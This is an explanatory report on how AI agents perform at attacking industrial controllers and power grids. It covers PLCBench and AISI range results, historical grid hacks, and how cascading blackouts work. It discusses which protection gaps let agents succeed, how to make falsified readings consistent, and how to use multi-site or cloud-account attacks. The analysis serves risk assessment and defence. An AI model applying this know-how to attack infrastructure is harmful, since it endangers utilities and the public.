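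PLCBench tests whether an AI agent can acquire this understanding during the attack. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, who work mainly at Zhejiang University, took four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers and connected each to a computer that simulated an industrial process in real time. The simulation supplied the sensor readings and responded to the PLC's commands. The four processes were a single tank, a heated process, one that combined level and temperature, and a system of four connected tanks.

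The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some readings from the process. It did not receive the PLC's program, the protocol the PLC used or a list of which stored value controlled what. It had up to 100 actions and an hour. To succeed, it had to keep the process in the harmful condition for 30 consecutive seconds, according to records that the agent could neither see nor change.

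Before the attacks, the researchers checked that each process stayed safe for an hour when nobody interfered. They also ran a script with full knowledge of the system to confirm that the harmful goal was possible, so an agent's failure did not simply reflect a broken test. They kept the equipment on an isolated network, without an internet connection like the one AISI's agents misused in July 2026.

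Five models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs. Of these, 75 (31.3%) succeeded.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started with access to the PLC | 240 | |
| Found the service that communicates with the PLC | 191 | 49 |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 1 |
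| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Most of the failed runs fall into two groups. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but did not sustain the harmful condition. In only five runs, it obtained a valid reading but never changed a relevant value. Overall, the agent obtained a reading in 59% of runs, changed a relevant value in 96% of those, and sustained the effect in 55% of the runs that got that far. The overall success rate is the product of these three percentages.

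#### Why 98 runs never obtained a reading

Nearly all of these failures happened on two of the four PLCs. Agents obtained a reading in only 24 of 120 runs on those two, compared with 118 of 120 on the others. On one of the difficult PLCs, every agent found the right service, but most could not establish a working connection. On the other, most agents did not find the service. Only GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash obtained a reading from either.

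An unfamiliar interface can therefore stop an agent, but it is a fragile defence. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol for every process. The agent changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and sustained the harmful condition in half of them. On the real PLCs, it had succeeded in a similar share (55%) of the runs in which it changed a relevant value. The simpler interface made it easier to send commands but not to control the process.

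Once an agent could read from a real PLC, it could almost always change something, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the PLCs open to changes. A plant that allowed only approved computers to write to its PLCs would be harder to attack.

#### Why 62 runs changed the process but did not sustain the effect

In 22 of these runs, the agent never held even the warning condition for 5 seconds. In the other 40, it did, but then either the process recovered or the agent could not meet every part of the goal at once.

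The four connected tanks were harder to attack than the single tank. In runs where agents changed a relevant value, they succeeded in 25 of 34 on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four tanks. To succeed on the four tanks, they had to get one nearly full while another stayed about half full. Water flowed between the tanks, so a change that helped with one could spoil the other.

The protective logic also had gaps. In the heated process, for example, the harmful range began 5 degrees below the temperature at which the PLC forced cooling. An agent that kept the temperature within those 5 degrees could succeed without triggering the protection. A lower cut-out might have prevented some successes, though it might also have interrupted normal production more often. The 31.3% figure therefore describes these programs, and tests on a plant with better or worse protection would produce a different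 one.

Success rates also varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, or 79%, while the other four together succeeded in 37 of 192, or 19%. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and sustained the harmful condition in 38 of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed a relevant value in 23 runs and held a warning condition in 20 of them, but sustained the harmful condition in only five. An attacker can choose the model, so GPT 5.5's score is a better indicator of risk than the average. Even GPT 5.5 was inconsistent, succeeding in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 combinations.

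Every agent in PLCBench began with network access to the PLC, so the test did not measure whether agents could gain that access. If an attacker had a hypothetical 10% chance of gaining access, the overall chance of a successful attack would be about 3% at the average success rate and 8% at GPT 5.5's.

### Why more information about the process helped

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they could see more of the process. They compared 90 runs with the usual readings to 90 matching runs with additional ones, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. Among runs that changed a relevant value, agents went on to sustain the harmful condition in 38 of 86 (44.2%) with the usual readings and 57 of 89 (64.0%) with the additional ones. The agents were no better at finding the PLC or reading from it, because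 they had already done both in all 90 runs with the usual readings.

The additional readings probably helped the agents work out why an attempt had failed. Suppose an agent changes a value to raise a temperature, and the temperature stays the same. The agent may have changed the wrong value, the controller may have reduced the heating to compensate, or the temperature may take a few minutes to rise. The agent should try another value in the first case, deal with the controller in the second and wait in the third. It can't tell these cases apart from the temperature alone, but if it also sees the heater's power fall just after the change, it can tell that the controller is compensating.

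Engineers who tune control loops and operators who run the plant need the same information, and hiding it from them would make the plant less safe. Zhou and colleagues instead recommend separating access to detailed monitoring data from permission to change values, so that an intruder who gains one does not automatically gain the other.

The comparison covers only two PLCs and three processes. Several kinds of information were added at once, so the comparison cannot show which helped. But it suggests that a stolen password for a plant's monitoring screens could be more useful to an attacker than it seems, even if the screens cannot send commands.

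### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Frenos tested only the models' ability to plan attacks. Its researchers gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, according to Sabin.

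The other results are harder to interpret. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did better than all three, at 36.2%, while the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. A model could have scored low because it lacked the knowledge, refused to help or was poorly suited to the test setup. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or find out which explanation is right.

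Testing plans on paper also leaves out the difficulties that stopped many agents in PLCBench. A plan can identify the right value to change and still fail because the controller compensates. In PLCBench, 62 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value still failed. If Frenos's plans failed at the same rate, a 90% success rate in planning would become about 49% in practice, even with access to the equipment. This is only an illustration, since the models and targets were different.

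CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes Frenos's product as a platform for simulated OT penetration testing, which alarming results could help to sell. The figures may still be accurate, and co-founder Harry Thomas pointed out that a better setup could have raised the scores. But the study is weaker evidence than PLCBench, which names its models and describes how it scored them.

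Planning help can still matter to an attacker who has access but lacks OT knowledge. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered another report, which found that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use.

### Getting through the office network first

Agents in PLCBench started at the equipment, while those in Cooling Tower started with a foothold in a simulated network and had to get through its IT sections before they could attack the industrial part. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April 2026 after getting stuck in the IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the result provided almost no information about its skill with industrial equipment.

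The same model was already strong on ordinary networks. In AISI's other range at the time, The Last Ones, an agent has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Weeks earlier, the previous version had failed before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also given this version to its partners.

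Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But an attacker may need only one success. At a true rate of 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures and shut the attacker out.

AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results.

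### What the tests leave out

The most important omission from AISI's ranges is a defender. They had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so an agent could make repeated, conspicuous attempts without being stopped. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching an agent at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an agent that made no mistakes would finish undetected only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would do so 72% of the time, so small differences in detection can matter more than the differences between models.

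PLCBench also left out the plant's operators. In a real plant, an operator might notice a tank filling when it should be draining and switch to manual control or close a valve by hand. Whether they could do so in time depends on the process. Thirty seconds gives an operator little time to react, but it may also be too short to cause damage. The researchers did not measure operators' response times, and they could not measure damage to equipment because the process was simulated.

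The test also did not include independent safety equipment, such as a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the PLC commands. PLCBench's protective logic ran on the PLC that the agent was attacking. Zhou and colleagues recommend that dangerous processes have separate safety devices that an attacker cannot reach through the same connection.

The tests are also small compared with a power grid. PLCBench used one PLC at a time, and CritBench imitated individual substation devices. An attacker who wanted a large blackout might have to disable many sites at nearly the same time. With a 79% chance of success at each site, the rate GPT 5.5 achieved in PLCBench, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at all of ten sites if the outcomes were independent. If all ten sites used the same equipment with the same settings, the chance could be close to 79%. Using varied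 equipment therefore offers some protection, although it makes maintenance harder for the utility.

The tests understate the risk in some ways. In PLCBench, 40 of the runs counted as failures held the process in a warning condition for at least 5 seconds, which could have been a serious incident in a real plant. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt an essential service. Real attackers also have no reason to stop at the tests' limits of 100 actions or one hour.

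### Results for newer models

Developers have released stronger models than most of those tested here. Two later experiments give some idea of the difference, though neither repeats CritBench or PLCBench.

In the Booz Allen laboratory test of October 2026, AI models met every objective. According to Townsend, they started from a compromised device or account at the network's edge and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reported that they also manipulated physical equipment within that time. The accounts differ on what the models had finished by then, but in both, the attack began after the outer defences had been breached.

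The other is AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which despite its name represents a company's office network, not a power plant. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, described it as a hardened network with no planted attack path, so the agents had to find weaknesses the designers had not put there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

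GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A member of the public who asked the same model to attack a company might not get the same result.

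Zero Energy does not test OT skill, but it does test the kind of IT work that stopped Mythos Preview in Cooling Tower in April. By December, two models could do such work reliably on a harder network, at least without defenders. Attackers may not have to wait long for similar skill in a model they can download, since the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

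The best models in CritBench and PLCBench, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The CritBench and PLCBench scores probably understate what the strongest models of December 2026 could do with the same access to the same equipment.

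## What did past hacks of power systems take, and what did they achieve?

Skilled hackers have caused blackouts without AI. They cut power in Ukraine in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022, each time for less than a day. In December 2025, attackers broke into more than 30 energy sites in Poland, but no customers are known to have lost heat or electricity.

In the table below, preparation runs from the first known sign of the intruders to the attack, so the true time may be longer.

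| Attack | Preparation | What the attackers reached | Outage | How service returned or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 19 months | Three regional power companies; about 225,000 customers lost power | Up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About 2 to 11 months | One substation near Kyiv; 202.9 megawatts lost | 75 minutes | Staff switched to manual control |
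| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least 3 months | Substations of one organisation; number of customers unknown | Less than a day | Unknown |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | At least 3 weeks | At least 30 sites | None | Farms kept generating without remote control |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | Up to 9 months | The internal network of a plant that heats nearly 500,000 customers' premises | None | Security software stopped the attack |
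| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | 11 days | Controllers at a plant that heats 50,000 residents' homes | None for customers; a turbine stopped briefly | Staff reloaded backups |

### 2015: intruders at the operators' screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. One customer can be a whole household, so the number of people without power was probably higher. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, and most researchers attribute it to Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence service.

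*The Subversive Trilemma*, a peer-reviewed 2021 study by Maschmeyer, traces the operation to May 2014, when the group emailed employees an infected document about Ukraine's railways. After someone opened it, the hackers needed about five months to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives a shorter timeline that starts in March 2015. It also identifies long reconnaissance as the attackers' greatest strength. The attackers had to learn three different control programs, one for each of the three companies.

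The attackers logged in remotely with stolen passwords and used the operators' own software to open the breakers, so the outage itself did not depend on a zero-day. Accounts differ on whether the attack as a whole needed one. SANS and E-ISAC found no exploit code in this attack, while Maschmeyer cites a report that Sandworm was using a Windows zero-day against energy companies in October 2014.

The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They erased computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to substations, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with calls. But staff restored power within six hours by switching to manual control. Restoring the computers took much longer, and two months later the companies were still running with restrictions. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

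The attackers were also lucky. According to Maschmeyer, all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and none acted on it.

### 2016: the most dangerous step failed

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm disconnected a substation near Kyiv. The utility switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished within 75. Maschmeyer estimates that the lost 202.9 megawatts could have supplied around 600,000 Ukrainian households, based on average consumption rather than a count of homes that lost power.

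This time malware sent the commands to the breakers, so nobody had to click through the operators' screens. Its programmers only had to teach it to "speak" the grid's communication protocols, not find flaws in them, according to WeLiveSecurity (2017), the security company ESET's news site. That took specialist knowledge, but the rest of the intrusion did not. Slowik (2018) wrote in *Anatomy of an attack* that its techniques would be recognisable "even to a junior penetration tester".

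According to Slowik's timeline, the attackers had entered the office network by October 2016, and possibly in January. They reached the control network by 1 December and caused the outage only 16 days later. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation, but he starts from the emails of May 2014 and so includes the work for the previous attack.

Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that the attackers' main goal was most likely to destroy equipment, rather than to cause the blackout. It inferred this from the malware's design, so the goal remains uncertain. The attackers also tried to disable protective relays. Without working relays, a short circuit could have damaged equipment after staff quickly restored power by hand. But the programmers had made a mistake with the relays' network addresses, so the messages meant to disable them had no effect.

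### 2022: faster, with a narrower effect

Sandworm's later attacks took less preparation. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an attempt in April 2022 to black out part of Ukraine with a new version of the 2016 malware.

Another attack that October did cut power. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security company Mandiant's investigation. The hackers were inside the organisation's network by June and may have taken as little as two months to prepare the part of the attack aimed at the industrial control system. They saved time by using functions already built into the control software, which was an old version its maker no longer supported.

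Proska and colleagues found that the attack had fewer disruptive parts than those of 2015 and 2016. Two days after the outage, the hackers released a wiper (malware that destroys data), but only in the office network. They did not wipe the SCADA system, though doing so would have hidden more of the evidence. Proska and colleagues suspect that the people involved coordinated poorly.

They did not publish how many customers were affected or explain how power returned. SC Magazine, citing the news site CyberScoop, reported that the outage lasted less than a day. Missiles hit Ukrainian infrastructure at the same time, including in the same city, so it is hard to tell how much the hack added to the damage.

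### 2025: more than 30 sites in Poland

The attack on Poland came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, describes how intruders disabled communication and control devices at at least 30 wind and solar farms. Many of the devices still had their default passwords, and remote logins didn't require a second proof of identity.

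The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. The attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but CERT Polska calculated that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

At a large heat and power plant, signs of intruders went back to March 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On the day of the attack, security software stopped data-wiping malware that was already running on more than 100 machines. The attackers then tried a modified version, which also failed.

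The attackers had more success at a smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that they had reached it from a hacked wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. After about a week of reconnaissance, they stopped several PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

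The plant's managers at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Utilities elsewhere may have mistaken similar attacks for ordinary faults, so the public record of successful hacks could be incomplete.

On the day of the Polish attack, the attackers also hit a manufacturing company with a wiping script that an AI model had probably written. The script used a method that looked faster than overwriting whole files but was slower. Investigators could not have seen whether the attackers also used AI to read documents or plan the operation.

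CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group known as Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group has ties to Russia's Federal Security Service, and that ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group.

### Breaking equipment takes more knowledge than stopping it

The attackers in Poland needed about a week inside the plant's network to stop a turbine. Damaging a machine is harder, because the attacker also has to defeat its protection.

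Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known example. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Its developers needed to know the plant's equipment, how it was arranged and which speeds would cause damage. Maschmeyer puts the development time at five years. Stuxnet spread to many computers around the world but did little physical harm elsewhere, because it was built for one arrangement of machines.

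In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The attackers had developed Triton for one manufacturer's controllers, but they still made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed exposed their intrusion.

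### Volt Typhoon: access without disruption

The longest known intrusions into US utilities have caused no outages. In February 2024, American and allied security agencies attributed a series of them to Volt Typhoon, a group they said worked for the Chinese state. The group had entered the office networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. China denies involvement.

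The group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt OT during a crisis or war. In one published case, the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts and took information about how the utility ran its control equipment.

An intruder in an office network still has to reach the control network and prepare an attack that has a physical effect. The intruder can also lose access at any time, for example when the utility replaces a router or changes its passwords. Sandworm had reached the control systems in Ukraine about 14 months before the 2015 blackout.

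But five years is long enough to do much of this work, and a group preparing for a war has good reason to stay hidden until it starts. The lack of outages is therefore weak evidence about what Volt Typhoon could do. The group may be unable to cause one, or it may not yet have had a reason to.

### What limited the attackers

The attackers had to learn each site separately, which often took longer than getting in. A password stolen from one company is usually useless at the next, and even a reusable tool needs a list of the local equipment. Poland was a partial exception, because many of the farms had the same devices with the same default passwords. This let attackers damage about 30 sites in one morning, but they did the same simple thing at most of them.

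The attackers' tools also failed often. The 2016 malware sent messages to the wrong addresses, Triton's developers accidentally shut down their target, and the wiper at the large Polish plant set off an alarm. An attacker can rarely rehearse on the real system, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

When an attack did work, staff restored power by hand. They could do this because a breaker that opens on a false command is normally undamaged and can be closed again. Recovery would take longer at a utility that had cut its field staff or removed its manual controls. It would also take longer if transformers had burned out, since a replacement can take months to arrive.

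The attackers may also have held back. In Poland, they damaged communications at the wind and solar farms but did not stop the farms from generating power. Restraint is hard to confirm, because an attacker who chooses not to cause more damage looks the same as one who does not know how. But states have reasons to be cautious. A deadly blackout could provoke retaliation, and attackers usually lose secret access to a system once they use it.

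Maschmeyer argues that these limits are connected. Hackers want speed, intense effects and control over the outcome, but improving one tends to make the others worse. Sandworm spent longer preparing the 2016 attack than the 2015 one and aimed for more damage, but its malware partly failed. Sandworm prepared the 2017 NotPetya attack in only six months. That malware spread by itself and measurably reduced Ukraine's economic output, but Sandworm lost control of it, and it caused damage far beyond its target. The October 2022 attack, which came after Maschmeyer's study, also fits the pattern, since it was quicker but narrower.

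This evidence comes from a handful of operations, mostly by one group in one conflict. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. But Ukraine should have been a relatively easy target, because the attackers knew the language and many of the country's industrial sites used Russian technology. If preparation took over a year even there, a similar team would probably have needed at least as long in an unfamiliar country.

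### Which of these limits could AI ease?

AI could help most with learning a site. Attackers have to learn how a system works before they can manipulate it, which "takes time," as Maschmeyer wrote in Lawfare. Much of the work is reading manuals, translating documents, sorting stolen files and mapping which computer controls which device. A model can do all of this quickly and in any major language. If a model had made the learning stage of the 2015 attack ten times faster, that stage would have taken six weeks instead of 14 months, and the whole operation would have taken about six and a half months instead of 19.

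The real saving might have been smaller, because the hackers probably did not work on Ukraine's grid every day and may have waited for the right moment to attack. In 2022, for instance, Sandworm may have had its attack ready almost three weeks before using it.

AI could also let a small team attack more places at once. In 2015, several people had to operate breakers at three companies at about the same time. Copies of an AI agent could do this at 30 companies without 30 trained crews. But each extra target makes discovery more likely. If each company had a 10% chance of noticing the intruders and warning the others, the attack would stay secret 73% of the time with three targets, but only 4% of the time with 30.

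AI would help less with making attack tools reliable. A model could check code for mistakes like the one in the 2016 malware, but code that looks correct can still have the wrong physical effect, as it did in many of the agents' attempts in PLCBench. Attackers can reduce this risk by testing on the same equipment, and SANS and E-ISAC were highly confident that the 2015 group did so. An AI model can help design such a test, but someone still has to get the hardware and set it up.

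Manual recovery would remain a strong defence, because no software can stop a technician from closing a breaker by hand. But an AI agent could make it harder to restore computers. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers stayed connected for more than two and a half hours after staff began repairs, and CERT Polska does not report that they undid any of the repairs. An agent could keep disabling repaired devices until staff disconnected the network.

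So far, the groups able to cut power by hacking have mostly worked for states, which have territory, trade and armed forces to lose. AI gives governments no new political motive for a blackout and does not remove their fear of retaliation, but it could give the necessary skills to criminal gangs or terrorist groups, which have less to fear and might not show the same restraint.

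## How could an attack on part of the grid black out a whole region?

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut off power to about 225,000 customers. In August 2003, without any attacker, overgrown trees and a failed alarm system led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It spread so far because it was a cascading failure. An attacker trying to black out a region would probably have to start such a cascade, since disabling every site separately would take far more work.

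### How one failure causes the next

When a power line disconnects, its share of the power immediately moves to the remaining lines. Suppose a city needs 320 megawatts and gets it from four lines, each carrying 80 megawatts and able to carry 100. If one fails, the other three have to carry about 107 each. If a relay then disconnects one of those, the last two have to carry 160 each, and they soon disconnect too. The city loses all 320 megawatts, even though the three lines left after the first failure could carry 300.

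Disconnecting 20 megawatts of demand after the first failure would have kept the other 300 megawatts supplied. Automatic load shedding can do this, but only if it disconnects enough customers in the right place and in time.

Operators often have time to react at first, because an overloaded line takes several minutes to heat up, expand and sag, sometimes into a tree. The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive any single loss, which gives operators a chance to rearrange power flows before the next one. If they don't, voltage problems can speed up the cascade. Heavily loaded lines lower the voltage, and a relay that measures high current and low voltage may disconnect a healthy line because the readings look like a short circuit. Failures then follow within seconds, too fast for people to stop them.

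### North America, 2003: operators without alarms

At 15:05 on 14 August 2003, the grid in northern Ohio could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The grid started to collapse an hour later, largely because its operators did not know what was happening.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed shortly after 14:14. The server that ran it failed at 14:41, and the backup server at 14:54. FirstEnergy's computer staff were working on the servers, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the system still collected correct measurements, which operators could have found by checking one screen after another, but they had no reason to look.

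From 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's main lines disconnected after touching trees. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators relied on their own outdated information and discounted the warnings.

The region's reliability coordinator should have provided a second check. But its monitoring software had stopped producing reliable results at 12:15 because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to switch the automatic checks back on before going to lunch. The software was not fully working again until 16:04.

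Two minutes later, a relay disconnected another major line that had no short circuit. The relay worked as designed, but the line's combination of high current and low voltage triggered it as a distant fault would. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and parts of the United States waited four days for power. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

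The cascade stopped partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance and denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed them. Some areas also separated from the failing grid with enough generation to supply themselves, helped by automatic load shedding. Most of New England kept its power this way.

FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The utility had no adequate system for doing this automatically when the voltage fell. The Task Force's simulations suggest that such a system might have reduced or prevented the overloads that spread the cascade.

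NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the blackout on the decisions of people and organisations rather than on a failed alarm or a tree. This matters for estimating what an attacker could do, because the same alarm failure might have caused no outage on a grid with trimmed trees and a working second check.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: when load shedding could not help

In 2003, the voltage fell too low. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, it rose too high.

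Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators or coils called shunt reactors absorb it.

A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. According to its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), operators had just calmed oscillations in the grid with measures that also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar farms did not adjust their reactive power in response, and some conventional generators did not absorb it as the rules required. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time.

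Three groups of generators in Spain, producing 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, then disconnected within 20 seconds. This removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Four seconds after the third group disconnected, the ordinary lines to France and Morocco did as well, and the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed.

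Together, the three groups had produced about 2,000 megawatts, less than the 3,000 that grid operators in continental Europe hold in reserve for sudden losses. But reserves replace lost power, which does not necessarily lower the voltage. Automatic load shedding also disconnected customers, but this reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), which had an interest in blaming others, said that the grid had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommended and that certain generators had failed to control the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. The factors it listed include the manually operated reactors and Spain's upper voltage limit. At 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in Portugal, that limit left little margin before generators disconnected.

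Disconnecting the same 2,000 megawatts on another day would probably not have caused a blackout. To plan a blackout like this one, an attacker would have to know how the grid's voltage controls would behave at that moment, which the grid's own operators did not fully understand.

### How fast does the frequency fall?

In a shortage of power, the energy stored in the spinning generators slows the fall in frequency. Engineers often express this energy as an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full capacity. With this constant, the initial fall in frequency is:

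rate of fall = lost power × normal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

Suppose an invented grid has a capacity of 30 gigawatts, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a normal frequency of 50 hertz. If it suddenly loses 3 gigawatts, the rate is:

3 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 hertz per second

If this rate continued and load shedding began at 49 hertz, relays would start to disconnect customers after 1.6 seconds. Disconnecting 1.5 gigawatts of demand would halve both the shortage and the rate at which the frequency was falling. Disconnecting another 1.5 gigawatts would stop the fall.

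In a grid ten times as large, the same loss would lower the frequency by only 0.0625 hertz per second, so reserves would have 16 seconds to respond before the frequency reached 49 hertz. This is one reason neighbouring countries connect their grids, and why a region becomes more fragile when its connections fail.

The formula describes only the first moment. It omits reserves, load shedding and the small drop in demand as motors slow down. It also omits line limits, further disconnections and voltage, so it could not have predicted the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

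### Scenario one: acting at many sites at once

An attacker could try to disconnect more generation than the reserves can replace. In the invented grid, if the reserves covered 3 gigawatts, the attacker would have to disconnect at least eight 400-megawatt power stations.

AI would help an attacker mainly by supplying more labour. If each attempt to disconnect a station had an independent 70% chance of success, an attacker who prepared eight stations would have only a 6% chance of disconnecting them all. An attacker who prepared 12 would have a 72% chance of disconnecting at least eight. Preparing the four spare stations would take a human team much longer, but might take little extra effort with AI agents. Each extra station would also give defenders another chance to discover the plan.

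Opening breakers at many sites does not necessarily start a cascade. The 2015 outage in Ukraine, for example, stayed local. Cutting off customers removes demand as well as supply, so it doesn't create the same shortage as losing a power station. Disconnecting generation may not start a cascade either, if the sites are as small as the wind and solar farms in Poland.

The attacker would still have to overcome reserves and load shedding, and, to damage equipment, protective relays as well. Staff could also close undamaged breakers by hand. The attacker would need to know how much reserve was available on the day, which depends on demand, weather and maintenance.

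### Scenario two: false information in a control room

FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms by accident. An attacker could disable alarms deliberately, or show operators false measurements so that they ignored a real problem or reacted to an imaginary one.

A single false reading is fairly easy to detect. The power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses, so a false reading will conflict with the others. An attacker who had stolen a model of the grid could use AI to make many false readings consistent with one another. AI could also imitate colleagues' voices in telephone calls like the ones that gave FirstEnergy's operators correct information in 2003.

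However, false information does not overload a line by itself. FirstEnergy's grid ran without working alarms for about 50 minutes before the first of its main lines touched a tree and failed, and the cascade started only after several more lines failed. An attacker would have to wait for similar failures, cause them separately, or trick the operators into causing them.

Independent measurements would also limit the deception. Relays would still respond to local conditions, and neighbouring utilities can compare readings from each end of the lines they share. In 2003, warnings from neighbours failed because the operators did not believe them, so utilities need a rule for what to do when a neighbour's data conflicts with their own. A separate alarm that sounds when the main alarm system stops would also help.

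### Scenario three: misusing accounts that control many small devices

Many solar panels, home batteries and car chargers connect to cloud services run by manufacturers or installers. One account may control thousands of devices, so someone who misused it could send a command to all of them at once.

Security researchers found a flaw in one manufacturer's solar inverters, which convert a panel's output into grid electricity. The flaw could have let an attacker shut down many inverters at once. About 100,000 vulnerable devices were accessible online, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. Marlon Starkloff, who heads the company that found it, estimated that compromising the devices took one hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. His estimate was not based on a timed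 comparison.

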